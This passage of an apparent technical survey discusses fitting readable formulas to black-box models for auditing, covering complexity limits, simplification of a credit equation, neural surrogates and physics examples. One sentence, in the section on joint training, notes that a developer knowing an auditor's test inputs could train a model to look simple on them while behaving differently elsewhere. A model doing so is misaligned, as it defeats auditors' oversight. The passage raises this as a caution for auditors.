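Some researchers think that formulas are often the wrong thing to show people in the first place. One of them is van der Schaar, who co-developed the symbolic metamodels described earlier. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024), in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, object that limits on size have no basis in how people actually analyse a formula. They used PySR to fit a measured curve of the stress in a piece of aluminium as it stretches. An engineer can describe such a curve in a sentence: it rises in a straight line, bends where the metal starts to deform permanently, peaks, and declines until the metal breaks. A straight-line formula had an R² of only 0.53. To reach 0.97, PySR needed

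168 · cos((7.23 − cos(e^(−421x))) · (x − 2.03)) − 88.1.

Hardly anyone could find the peak in that by reading it, while a graph shows it at once. (The survey's score for this formula is about 57, almost the same as for sin(√cos x), which seems generous.)

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar would keep the arithmetic but replace the named functions with curves that the reader looks at. They propose two rules for keeping such an expression transparent:

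- Applying a function of one variable to a transparent expression gives another transparent expression, because the reader can plot the function.
- Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two transparent expressions is allowed if they have no inputs in common.

The second rule exists because parts with separate inputs vary independently, so an auditor can combine their ranges directly. If one part runs from 1 to 2 and the other from 3 to 5, their product runs from 3 to 10. This method fails when the parts share an input. For x between 0 and 1, x − x² stays between 0 and 0.25, but combining the separate ranges of x and x², which both run from 0 to 1, would give a range from −1 to 1.

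The 42-factor product passes both rules, and so does sin(√cos x), which has only one input and can be plotted on one graph. The cardiovascular formula fails because age and blood pressure each appear twice and no rewriting can separate them. This also causes its odd behaviour. On these examples the rules do better than the survey's score, although they rest on an assumption about how people take expressions apart, while the score is based on readers' answers. The rules are loose enough to be useful, since 86 of 100 well-known physics equations can be written in a form that obeys them.

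Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *No Equations Needed*, go further and drop the formula altogether. They work with quantities that change over time, such as the concentration of a drug in the blood. The usual approach is to find an equation for the rate of change and then analyse it. They call the equation's symbols its syntax and the resulting behaviour its semantics, and argue that people want the equation mainly for the behaviour. A drug developer, for example, wants to know when the concentration peaks, and that it never goes negative and eventually falls to zero. Working this out from an equation can take time and expertise, and may be impossible if the equation is complicated enough. Editing the equation is also awkward, because it is rarely obvious which symbol to change to move the peak.

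Their alternative predicts a description of the curve directly. For example, if a population has a limit of 2.8 and starts below 1.4, its growth speeds up and then slows down. If it starts between 1.4 and 2.8, growth only slows down, and if it starts above 2.8, the population shrinks towards the limit. A second component then draws a curve to match this description. Nobody has to solve an equation, and an expert who disagrees with the shape can change it. So far the method handles only a single quantity that depends on its starting value, so it can't yet describe a credit model with dozens of inputs.

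### What algebra can check

Pictures work best for one input at a time. In Kacprzyk and van der Schaar's 2024 tests on a physics formula for the rate at which energy radiates, a model made of one curve per input reached an R² of only 0.44. Adding a heat map for every pair of inputs raised it to 0.84, against 0.99 for a black box, but Kacprzyk and van der Schaar concede that heat maps are harder to understand than curves. With ten inputs, an auditor would need a billion graphs to see the curve for one input at every combination of ten values for each of the other nine.

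A formula can settle some questions for all of those combinations at once. Differentiating the cardiovascular formula showed earlier that the risk starts to fall once b passes e^a / 2. Since b can't exceed 1, that can happen only if a is below ln 2 (about 0.69). For anyone above that age on the rescaled axis, the predicted risk never falls as blood pressure rises. For everyone younger, it falls near the top of the blood-pressure scale, except at the very bottom of the age scale, where the risk is always zero. An auditor who had only graphs for a = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would have seen nothing wrong.

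An auditor can also make simpler checks with the formula. If an input doesn't appear in it, the formula's output can't respond to that input directly. If the formula contains a division, the auditor can look for inputs that make the denominator zero. The auditor can calculate the formula's output outside the range of any graph, for instance at an age higher than any in the data. These checks apply only to the formula, so the auditor still has to query the black box to see whether it behaves the same way.

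Analyzing a formula takes algebra, and the objection about expertise is fair for a clinician who has not used calculus since school. Software can do most of the algebra for a short formula. It can also draw any graph the clinician asks for, whereas getting a formula back from a graph requires a new search. It probably makes sense to give most auditors the formula with a few graphs drawn from it, including one for each place where the algebra shows a change of direction.

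## The trade-off between fidelity and readability

Adding terms to a formula usually brings it closer to the black box but makes it harder to read. The auditor has to decide how much disagreement with the black box to accept in exchange for a shorter formula. For some black boxes, a formula with five nodes is nearly as accurate as one with fifty, while for others no formula of readable length is a close approximation.

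### Three versions of the problem

Let D(f, g) be the disagreement between the black box f and a formula g on a stated set of inputs, and let C(g) be the formula's complexity. The auditor can set up the search in three ways:

- minimise D(f, g) + λ · C(g), where λ is the price of one extra node
- minimise D(f, g) while keeping C(g) at or below a limit K
- minimise C(g) while keeping D(f, g) at or below a tolerance δ

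*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) states the goal as a sum of unfaithfulness and complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues wrote LIME's objective the same way. For text, though, they made the complexity penalty infinite for any explanation with more than K words, which in practice limits explanations to K words.

The earlier search front, with losses of 1.0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.08 at sizes 1, 3, 5 and 9, shows how λ affects the choice of formula. The five-node formula has the lowest sum of loss and size penalty for any λ between 0.005 and 0.2 per node. The auditor could therefore be wrong about λ by a factor of ten, using 0.1 instead of 0.01 for example, and still get the same formula.

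A penalty can also miss good formulas. If the loss at size 3 were 0.6, no value of λ would select that formula, because the five-node formula beats it when λ is below 0.25 and the constant beats it when λ is above 0.2. A limit of three or four nodes would still find it. For an audit, a size limit is probably the better choice anyway, because it is easier to say how long a formula people can read than to choose a penalty per node.

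### Coverage

The auditor can also require the formula to hold for fewer cases, which can make it both shorter and more faithful. Poyiadzi and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the size of the region where a surrogate should hold, and treat it as a third quantity alongside fidelity and complexity.

In the cardiovascular example, with age a and blood pressure b again spread evenly, the earlier formula 0.64 · a · b has a mean squared error of 0.0013 among the younger half, with a below 0.5. The shorter formula 0.27 · a, fitted to that half alone, has an error of 0.0010. It does better because 0.64 · a · b misses the fall in young people's predicted risk at high blood pressure. But an auditor who read 0.27 · a would not learn about that fall, and the formula's error among the older half is 0.019, about twenty times as large.

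Poyiadzi and colleagues ran similar comparisons on small datasets. They fitted logistic regressions to a neural network within circles of different sizes around one case. The first input's weight was positive in the widest circle and negative in the narrower ones. On a diabetes dataset, surrogates fitted to smaller regions generally agreed more closely with the black-box model and used fewer inputs. They recommend looking at a range of sizes instead of trusting one.

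Fitting a formula to a smaller region doesn't always reduce the error. Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that the worst error can't increase, because the global formula can still be used in the smaller region. But the average error can increase. The best formula of the form c · a · b for the older half has an average error of 0.0020, compared with 0.0017 for the best one for everyone, because the older half is harder to fit.

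Readers of regional formulas must also learn where each formula applies. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) includes this information in the surrogate by pairing each set of if-then rules with a description of the cases it covers. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting the share of test cases with an acceptable local fit and flagging regions where the global surrogate is unreliable.

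Even inside its region, a surrogate can be accurate on average but wrong on the cases people apply it to. If an explanation mentions low income and a recent default, readers will apply it to people who have both. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) measured error separately on the cases that meet an explanation's conditions. Compared with a method built to be accurate on those cases, LIME had better average fidelity over the whole neighbourhood but did worse on the cases themselves.

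### Why a short formula must sometimes be wrong

A better search for formulas can't always remove the trade-off. A short formula that matched the black box's output on every input would be a short description of the black box. So if the black box has no short description, every short formula gives a different output on at least one input.

Most possible models have no short description. Suppose a model approves or refuses applicants based on 20 yes-or-no inputs. The inputs can distinguish about a million applicants, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible models. An alphabet of 32 symbols gives at most 2^250 formulas of 50 symbols, so almost none of these models can have a formula that short.

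Rao makes the argument precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. A formula counts as a program, apart from a fixed overhead for evaluating it. Rao defines two quantities for a black box f:

- ε(k), the smallest error that any explanation of at most k bits can achieve
- κ(δ), the smallest number of bits that brings the error down to δ

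An explanation of k bits can achieve an error of δ exactly when k is at least κ(δ), so a size limit and an error tolerance each determine a point on the same curve. By Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem, any explanation substantially simpler than f, measured in bits, must differ from f on at least one input.

### How much, where and whether it matters

The theorem guarantees only that the surrogate differs from the black-box model on at least one input. Rao's general lower bound on the worst error is the smallest amount by which a single output can change. For a yes-or-no model, that means one wrong decision, perhaps among a million possible applicants. For a probability rounded to four decimals, the bound is 0.0001, and for a probability that can take any value, it is zero.

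A stronger result covers models that assign yes or no to each input at random. Rao's proof shows that any explanation up to about 18% of the length of the full list of answers will be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. Rao claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list, but a program could store the answers for 60% of inputs, guess the rest, and be wrong on only about 20%. In any case, a lender's model does not assign answers at random, since such a model would be useless for lending.

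Rao also shows how complexity can grow with the number of inputs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the inputs do, and the auditor wants every error below 0.1. Rao's method divides the input space into a grid and stores one value per cell, which takes 64 cells for two inputs and about a trillion for ten. These counts are upper bounds, and some functions that meet the same condition are much simpler. The formula for the average of ten inputs, for example, fits on one line.

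A readable surrogate's disagreements with the black box may fall on inputs that never occur. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) turns a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, into the smallest single tree that makes the same decision on every possible input. In tests on six datasets, pruning that tree simplified it greatly without making its predictions worse. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) notes that such exact trees contain many regions that contribute little to classifying real samples. If an auditor requires agreement on every possible input, most of the formula may describe cases that never occur.

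The auditor also can't easily tell whether the argument applies to a particular black box. A network with a million weights may have learned only a · b, a formula with three nodes. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so in practice the auditor has to search for a short formula and check how well it fits the black box.

Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can read, and negligible error, but the proof doesn't fully support this. It shows that some error is certain for complex enough models, but not that the error is more than negligible. Rao's practical advice is sounder. A rule that requires explanations should state both how complex they may be and how much error is allowed.

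### Cutting down a 42-factor equation

The size of the loss has to be measured by experiment, and the most detailed experiment on equations is in *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026). *How Simple Can It Get?* simplifies an equation that was already the model, not an approximation of a black box. The equation came from a method that the same team introduced in *ECSEL* (2026). The results therefore show what happens when someone shortens a formula they already have, which is only half of an auditor's problem.

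The equation multiplies powers of the inputs and turns the result into a probability:

z = α · x₁^β₁ · x₂^β₂ · … , probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Before fitting, Lumadjeng and colleagues rescale every input to the range 0.01 to 10.01. Because the inputs are then all positive, z has the same sign for everyone and the raw probabilities all fall on one side of 50%. The equation can still rank people, but the researchers recalibrate the scores before treating them as probabilities.

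They used four public financial datasets. The largest has 395,492 loans and 42 inputs, and the fitted equation uses all 42. They then simplified each equation in steps:

1. The pruned equation keeps only the inputs with the largest exponents. The researchers keep as few as they can without losing more than 0.01 of predictive performance on validation data. For the loans, that leaves seven inputs in the printed example and six in a summary table.
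2. The directional rule replaces each remaining exponent with +1 or −1, so the score multiplies the inputs that raise the risk and divides by those that lower it.
3. The scorecard starts again from the pruned equation and turns each input into a yes-or-no condition, split at the median. The condition with the largest exponent is worth 5 points, and the others get proportionally fewer, with a minimum of 1.
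4. The tally counts how many of the same conditions hold.

The loan scorecard gives 5 points for high total interest received, 5 for low total payment, 2 for a long time since the last payment, 2 for a small last payment and 1 for each of three other conditions. It flags a loan at 11 points out of 17. These payment records exist only once a loan is under way, so a lender could use the model to monitor loans but not to decide who gets one.

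In the table, the first number in each cell is PR-AUC, which measures how well a score ranks the rare bad cases above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of bad cases, which is given in brackets. The second number is rank fidelity, which measures how closely the score's ranking matches that of the full equation, using a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties.

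| Dataset | Full | Pruned | Directional rule | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default (0.101) | 0.886 / 1 | 0.885 / 0.85 | 0.642 / 0.57 | 0.329 / 0.21 | 0.300 / 0.20 |
| Account fraud (0.094) | 0.647 / 1 | 0.647 / 0.85 | 0.639 / 0.83 | 0.333 / 0.67 | 0.291 / 0.66 |
| Credit default (0.221) | 0.380 / 1 | 0.377 / 0.82 | 0.381 / 0.74 | 0.303 / 0.38 | 0.334 / 0.53 |
| Card fraud (0.002) | 0.677 / 1 | 0.675 / 0.70 | 0.621 / 0.61 | 0.018 / 0.26 | 0.017 / 0.41 |

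Lumadjeng and colleagues call pruning "nearly free". It barely affects prediction, but it matters more to an auditor who wants to know how a system ranks people. The tau between the pruned and full card-fraud equations is 0.70, which means that, if there are no ties, they put 15% of pairs in opposite orders.

The directional rule matched the full equation's predictive performance on credit default but ranked people noticeably differently. On the loans, it lost over a quarter of the equation's PR-AUC. The rule is also vaguer in words than as a calculation. Given "Predict default when total interest received is high" and similar conditions for the other six inputs, a reader can't tell what to predict when four conditions point one way and three the other.

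The scorecards and tallies did badly, but the test put them at a disadvantage. The researchers fixed every split at the median to isolate the effect of yes-or-no conditions, whereas someone building a real scorecard would choose the splits. Median splits were far too broad for card fraud. The pruned equation has three inputs, and if the three conditions were independent, all of them would hold for an eighth of transactions. Even if those transactions included every fraud, only 1.4% of them would be fraudulent.

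### Predicting the damage

Two results in the same paper estimate the cost of a simplification in advance. One is a bound on pruning. Dropping a set of inputs changes the logarithm of z (ignoring its sign) by at most

L · (sum of the dropped exponents, ignoring signs),

where L is the largest size that the logarithm of a rescaled input can have, here ln 100, or 4.6. Dropping the smallest exponents makes this bound as small as possible, which is why the researchers prune that way.

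The bound is loose when many inputs are dropped. If each of the 35 inputs dropped from the loan equation had an exponent of 0.01, the bound would still allow z to change by a factor of five. An input with a small exponent can also have a large effect on a few people. A yes-or-no input is coded as 0.01 for no and 10.01 for yes, so with an exponent of 0.1 it doubles z for everyone with a yes. The smallest exponent in the printed seven-input loan equation is 0.12, so pruning would have removed this input. If only one borrower in a thousand had a yes, removing it would hardly change PR-AUC.

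The other result predicts the rank fidelity of the directional rule. Let β be the list of fitted exponents, d the list of their signs (with 0 for dropped inputs), and Σ the covariance matrix of the logarithms of the inputs, which records how much they vary and move together. Then the correlation between the two log-scores is

ρ = βᵀΣd / √(βᵀΣβ · dᵀΣd),

and the predicted tau is (2/π) · arcsin(ρ). For example, take exponents of 1.4, −0.9 and −0.4, and suppose the logarithms of the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally. Then ρ is 2.7 / √(2.93 · 3) = 0.91 and tau is 0.73, so the rule would order about 86% of pairs the same way as the equation.

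On three of the datasets, the prediction missed the observed tau by 0.017 on average and never by more than 0.039. On account fraud, it missed by 0.236 on average. The conversion from ρ to tau assumes roughly bell-shaped data, but the main inputs in the account fraud data are small counts, which produce many ties. An auditor could use the same calculation on a surrogate of this form, since it needs only the exponents and a sample of inputs, but it would predict agreement with the longer surrogate rather than with the black box.

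Approximating a black box with a formula and then shortening that formula both introduce error, and the errors can add up. Suppose the long formula's mean squared error against the black box is 5% of the variance of the black box's outputs, and the mean squared change from shortening it is another 5%. The short formula then has an R² of 0.90 against the black box if the two errors are uncorrelated, but only 0.80 if they are identical on every input. The auditor should therefore compare the short formula directly with the black box.

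### What finance staff and AI researchers preferred

Lumadjeng and colleagues also showed the four simplified forms for the loan and account-fraud datasets to 36 people. They compared 14 respondents who had a finance or risk background, including three who also did AI research, with 20 AI researchers. They left out the other two people, who had neither background.

Nearly everyone could read the forms at a basic level. When asked how a stated condition affected the prediction, 92% to 100% answered correctly, depending on the form. On average, respondents rated all three simpler forms as easier to understand than the pruned equation. They disagreed about which they would use:

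| Preferred form | Finance and risk | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% |
| Pruned equation | 14% | 10% |

The split is large, but the groups are small, and the study team calls the assessment exploratory. The raters didn't see how well each form predicted, so the AI researchers among them didn't know that their favourites had lost most of the loan model's performance. They also didn't rate the 42-input equation, so the study can't show how much pruning helped readers. Still, the split gives an auditor a reason to ask the intended readers which form they want before starting the search.

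### Training a black box that is easier to approximate

A developer could also train the black box to stay close to something simple, rather than leave it fixed. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2019) adds a penalty during training for behaviour that explanations fit badly. The explanations became more faithful and stable, and accuracy rose slightly. A later version by Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) includes a user study in which people found the resulting explanations more useful for a realistic task.

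In *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization with Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services*, Charalampakos, Tsouparopoulos and Koutsopoulos (2025) train a neural network and a weighted sum together. At each step, the algorithm updates the weighted sum to match the network, then updates the network in a direction that should reduce both its prediction error and its disagreement with the weighted sum. Performance in the table is an F1 score (higher is better) for the first two datasets and a squared error (lower is better) for the others.

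| Dataset | Performance, usual training | Performance, joint training | Squared gap to surrogate, usual | Squared gap to surrogate, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (F1) | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.000012 |
| MAGIC (F1) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.00003 |
| Housing (error) | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.014 |
| Power (error) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0009 |

According to the abstract, accuracy fell by less than three percentage points, but F1 on MAGIC fell by four points and the error on Housing rose by about a sixth.

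The tiny gaps in the first two rows are questionable. A weighted sum that tracks the network this closely would make almost the same decisions and should score almost the same F1, making the network unnecessary. Yet a linear model the researchers trained directly on MAGIC scored only 0.78. Either that model could have been better or the reported gaps are too small.

The larger objection is that joint training changes the system under audit. Charalampakos and colleagues found that training the two models side by side, without letting the surrogate influence the network, did not consistently improve agreement, so the gain came from altering the network. A formula for the new network can't explain why the old one refused someone a loan last year. An outside auditor with only query access also can't retrain the network. A developer who can, and who knows the auditor's test inputs, could train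 it to look simple on those inputs and behave differently elsewhere.

If the developer deploys the retrained network, the objection is much weaker, because the system itself has become simpler. The auditor still has to test the network on inputs that the developer didn't choose. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a related hybrid design in which simple rules handle the cases they can and the black box handles the rest. The cases handled by the rules don't need a surrogate.

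### Steep and nearly free

The trade-off is steep when the outputs come from several different mechanisms. *Mechanism-Separated Closed-Form Transition Modeling via Field Inversion and Symbolic Regression* (2026) fits formulas to physics data on the several ways smooth airflow turns turbulent. In five searches with different random seeds, no single formula had an error below 0.025, even with up to 185 nodes. A set with one formula per mechanism reached 0.001 with 184 nodes in total. These formulas were not surrogates for a black box, but a lender that treats mortgages and credit cards by different logic could pose the same difficulty. Fitting a separate formula to each type of loan would probably help more than allowing a longer single formula.

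Simplifying a formula loses little fidelity when one input dominates and the output consistently rises or falls with it. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) fits formulas to neural networks that distinguish two kinds of particle jet. For a network whose only input is the number of particles, n, the three-node formula 17.7/n ranks jets as well as the nine-node formula does. However, it estimates probabilities poorly, since it would give a jet with 10 particles a value of 1.77. Compared with a constant, the three-node formula reduces the error by 65%, the five-node formula by 99% and the nine-node formula by 99.95%. An auditor who needs only the ranking could use three nodes, but would want at least five if the probabilities matter.

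The trade-off gets steeper with more inputs. In the same study, each additional input typically adds at least five nodes, so a formula with all seven inputs would need 40 or more. A simple early check is to fit a plain weighted sum to the black box and compute its R², which Eshbaugh calls the linearity score. If the score is 0.99, a longer formula can improve the average fit only slightly.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds new predictors from a black box's explanations and finds that they predict real outcomes nearly as well as the black box. It also warns that an explanation spread over forty inputs would score well on this test but be useless to a practitioner.

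A short formula can also seem to lose little fidelity because what it leaves out is rare, like the lender's hidden penalty. Adding the penalty takes only four more nodes, but if it applied to 0.5% of applicants, R² would rise only from 0.995 to 1.

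## Formula or neural network as the surrogate

A second neural network can usually match a black box more closely than a short formula can, because it has thousands of adjustable numbers while the formula may have ten. The arguments for choosing the formula anyway, each of which has a weakness, are that people can inspect all of it, analyse it exactly, see how it behaves outside the data and print it, whereas the network would be another black box.

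### Inspecting the whole surrogate

In one experiment, *SymTorch* replaced a network of 4,611 weights and biases with three formulas containing 21 constants in total. A person can read every term of such formulas and see which inputs are missing.

Missing inputs can be informative. Another experiment treats Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, as a black box. A program sends it arithmetic questions, extracts the number from each reply and passes the results to PySR. One task was to count the 1s in a six-digit string such as 000101, and the formula for the model's answers contains only the first four digits. If the formula is right, changing the last two digits hardly affects the count, and a few queries would check that. A neural surrogate would take in all six digits, and nobody could tell from its weights that two of them made no difference. (There are only 64 such strings, so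 an auditor could also skip the surrogate and list the model's 64 answers.)

The advantage of a formula over a neural network disappears as the formula grows. *SymTorch* includes formulas fitted around individual people in a census dataset. One is the reciprocal of an expression in nine inputs, with brackets nested four deep and variable names like x₂₄. An auditor given a formula this complex may as well use a neural network, which has higher fidelity.

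### Exact analysis

Suppose a surrogate gives the log-odds of default as

z = 0.8a + 0.5b − 0.6ab,

where a and b are two inputs that each run from 0 to 2. A little calculus settles several questions for all applicants at once:

- **Slopes.** The slope of z in a is 0.8 − 0.6b. It is positive until b reaches 1.33 and negative after that. At b = 0, raising a by 1 multiplies the odds of default by 2.2. At b = 2, it multiplies them by 0.67.
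- **Interaction.** Each extra unit of b lowers the slope in a by 0.6, whatever the values of a and b.
- **Bounds.** With b fixed, z is a straight line in a, and vice versa, so its extremes must lie at the corners of the range. The four corner values are 0, 1.6, 1.0 and 0.2. The surrogate therefore never gives a probability of default below 50% or above 83%.

A simpler surrogate would miss most of this. If both inputs are evenly spread and independent, the best weighted sum has an R² of only 0.29. It assigns a weight of 0.2 to a, which is right on average but has the wrong sign for the third of applicants with b above 1.33.

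Importance scores for single cases also follow from the formula. Alaa and van der Schaar derive them from a Taylor expansion, which rewrites a function in terms of distances from a chosen case. For an applicant with inputs a₀ and b₀ and log-odds z₀, the expansion is

z = z₀ + (0.8 − 0.6b₀)(a − a₀) + (0.5 − 0.6a₀)(b − b₀) − 0.6(a − a₀)(b − b₀).

It is exact here because the formula has no higher powers. The two slopes serve as importance scores. For an applicant with a₀ = 1 and b₀ = 0.5, they are 0.5 and −0.1. For one with a₀ = 1 and b₀ = 1.8, they are −0.28 and −0.1. Input a matters more than input b for both applicants, but increasing a raises the output for the first and lowers it for the second.

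Dropping the last term leaves a weighted sum that holds near the chosen applicant. Alaa and van der Schaar therefore describe LIME as a special case of their expansion. LIME averages over a neighbourhood, however, so on a sharply curved function its weights can differ from the slopes at the point itself. Alaa and van der Schaar tested the scores on three artificial datasets with ten inputs, where the relevant inputs were known. Rankings from their formulas were competitive with those from L2X, a method designed for ranking inputs.

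The scores depend on how the interaction is divided between the inputs. In their full second-order version, Alaa and van der Schaar multiply out the last term and share parts of it between the inputs. In this example, the score for a is then 0.8a plus a constant for every applicant, and the reversal appears only in a separate interaction term, −0.6ab. Both versions are arithmetically correct, but an auditor who saw only the score for a would miss the reversal in the full version. An auditor who also had the formula could see it in either version.

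### Proofs about neural networks

Software can also compute the slopes of a neural network exactly, one point at a time, and some tools can prove statements about a whole range of inputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare 13 such tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task has a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Within a time limit, the tool must prove that the condition holds throughout the range or find a counterexample. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, supports many types of network, including transformers, the type behind most language models.

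α,β-CROWN calculates bounds on the output and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. A crude version of this for the formula above would add up the ranges of its three terms, which are 0 to 1.6, 0 to 1 and −2.4 to 0. This places z between −2.4 and 2.6. Splitting both inputs at 1 and treating the four squares separately narrows the range to −1.1 to 2.1. Further splitting brings it closer to the true range, 0 to 1.6. The real tools use much tighter bounds, but the principle is similar.

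An auditor could therefore get guarantees about a small neural surrogate too, which is a serious objection to the claim that only formulas allow exact analysis. But Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem, and some questions were hard to pose. Asking whether the risk ever falls as the input *a* rises means comparing two applicants, so the network appears twice in the question. The competition's original file format couldn't express that, and a version that could didn't arrive until 2026.

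A verifier also checks only the properties someone thinks to ask about. It could confirm that z sometimes falls as a rises and give an example, perhaps at b = 1.7. The formula shows the reversal and the exact threshold of 1.33 to an auditor who had no reason to suspect either. If the auditor already has a list of requirements, a verifier and a neural surrogate that fits the black box more closely may well be the better tools, though a proof about either surrogate doesn't cover the black box itself.

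### Behaviour outside the data

An auditor can run any surrogate on inputs outside the data, but a formula also shows which inputs to check, such as those that make a denominator zero.

Formulas are also more likely to go badly wrong out there. At a = b = 10, the formula above gives log-odds of −47, which no lender's model would produce on purpose. Division is worse. When Llama added pairs of three-digit numbers, x₀ and x₁, the formula that PySR ranked best was

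x₀ + x₁ · (1.07 + 1/(x₀ − 70.16) − ε · (x₁ + 1/(sin x₁ + 0.80))),

where ε stands for a small constant. For three-digit values of x₀, the term 1/(x₀ − 70.16) is never more than 0.034. At x₀ = 70 it is −6.25, so the formula's answer to 70 + 300 is about −1,500. It is very unlikely that the language model gives such an answer, and a single query would settle it.

The other fraction causes problems inside the tested range. Between 100 and 999, sin x₁ + 0.80 passes through zero nearly 300 times, and the formula diverges each time. This worsens the average fit only slightly because ε is tiny and the questions contain only whole numbers, which mostly miss the worst points. *SymTorch* interprets such terms as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic. But the search could also have fitted noise, since the plain sum x₀ + x₁ was on the Pareto front too. An auditor could check by querying the model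 on the sums for which the extra terms predict the largest errors.

Leaving division off the list of allowed functions prevents this kind of blow-up but also excludes some good formulas. If division is allowed, checking every denominator over the full range of inputs should be routine.

### Printing and recomputing

A formula fits in a report, and anyone with a calculator can check its results years later. A neural surrogate needs a file of weights and software to run it, and small numerical differences between software versions can occasionally matter. Ladner and colleagues had to specify exact versions of three programs for checking counterexamples, because an example very close to the limit could count as valid on one setup and invalid on another.

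This works only if the printed formula is complete. Nobody can recompute the addition formula without knowing ε. Changing ε from 0.0001 to 0.0002 lowers the result for 200 + 900 by 81. Readers also need the definition and scale of every input. The cardiovascular formula from earlier is useless to someone who doesn't know which real ages correspond to 0 and 1. It's safest to archive the formula as code, with its constants at full precision and a few worked cases, so later readers can detect a misprint.

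### A second black box

A neural network surrogate can help an auditor even though nobody can read it, because the auditor owns it. They can query it without limit, compute its slopes and run a verifier on it, all of which may be impossible with a vendor's system. It may also match the original more closely than a formula would, and it can take in text or images, which have no short list of named inputs to put in a formula.

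A surrogate that closely matches a network's outputs may not explain the network. Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, argues that fitting a formula to a network's outputs differs from interpreting the network, because the formula may rely on different features. The same argument applies to a second network used as the surrogate.

Wetzel also explains why classifiers are hard to turn into formulas. A network's output may depend on a simple quantity, such as z above, through a complicated curve, so a formula for the output has to describe both. His method uses only the direction in which the output rises fastest. At a = b = 0.5, the slopes of z with respect to a and b are 0.5 and 0.2, a ratio of 2.5. Any smoothly increasing function of z has the same ratio there, so the method can search for a formula with the right ratios everywhere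 and ignore the curve.

The method takes its slopes from the network itself. An auditor with query access could estimate them by slightly changing one input at a time, if the black box returns a number rather than just a yes or no.

### Forces inside a network

Some of the clearest successes with formulas come from physics. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) simulated particles under known forces and trained graph networks to predict how the particles accelerate. One component of each network computes a "message" for each pair of particles, and another adds up the messages and predicts the acceleration. The researchers then searched for formulas that fit the messages, and in many cases recovered the force laws used in the simulation.

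The design of the network strongly affected how well its messages matched the true forces. When each message could hold only as many numbers as there were spatial dimensions, the R² was at least 0.947 in all eight simulations reported. When a message could hold 100 numbers and training did not keep it compact, the R² never exceeded 0.036. A penalty that pushed most of the 100 numbers towards zero raised it to at least 0.977 in six of the eight simulations. *SymTorch* repeated the experiment on four types of force, with two messages for each. The search found the right form of the law for all eight messages from the networks with small messages, but for only four from the networks with 100 numbers and no penalty, even though the two designs predicted accelerations about equally well.

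So two equally accurate networks can differ in whether they contain a readable formula. An auditor who can only query the model can't examine the messages, and a lender has little reason to design its model around a formula that outsiders could extract. These results support the use of formulas by developers much more than by outside auditors.

### Formulas that beat the network

Cranmer and colleagues also applied the method to a problem with no known formula. They used a simulation of the universe with 215,854 clumps of dark matter, and predicted the density around each clump from the clumps nearby. The best formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

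They then removed the densest fifth of the data, repeated the whole procedure and tested both models on the removed data. The network's error rose from 0.063 on its training data to 0.142, while the formula's rose from 0.081 to 0.089.

*SymTorch* reports a similar result for the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions never settle down and in which tiny differences grow quickly. The network took ten measurements as input, each a mixture of the three underlying quantities, and learned to predict their rates of change. On a later stretch of the trajectory used for training, its mean squared error was 8.2, and replacing its central part with formulas raised this to 15.7. Both errors are small compared with the variance of about 8,600. But across 200 trajectories with other starting points, the version with formulas had a substantially lower error than the original network.

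The Lorenz equations never multiply more than two quantities together, and mixing the quantities linearly can't change that. Two of the three fitted formulas contain products of three quantities, so the formulas are not simply a rewritten version of the Lorenz equations. Those terms must come from the network's errors or from the search.

Both experiments are good evidence for using a formula to make predictions. They are mixed evidence for using one in an audit, because a formula that is right where the network is wrong misdescribes the network. Someone who assumed that the network behaved like the dark-matter formula would expect it to cope well with dense regions, where the network's error more than doubled. Cranmer and colleagues had also refitted the formula's constants to the real data, which improves accuracy but can reduce fidelity to the network.

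### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A formula can also reveal that a model has not learned what its accuracy suggests. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would go next, and it did so with an R² above 0.9999. To test whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, they trained it a little further to output the force on each planet and used PySR to fit formulas to the forces it predicted.

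By Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of solar systems gave five different wrong formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). A reader can see that three of the five omit the distance, and can work out that the double cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1, which would mean the force barely varies.

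A search can return nonsense simply because no short formula fits, so the particular formulas deserve little weight. The comparison model is more convincing evidence. Vafa and colleagues gave it the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same kind of search recovered Newton's law for every sample, so the search could evidently find the law when it was there.

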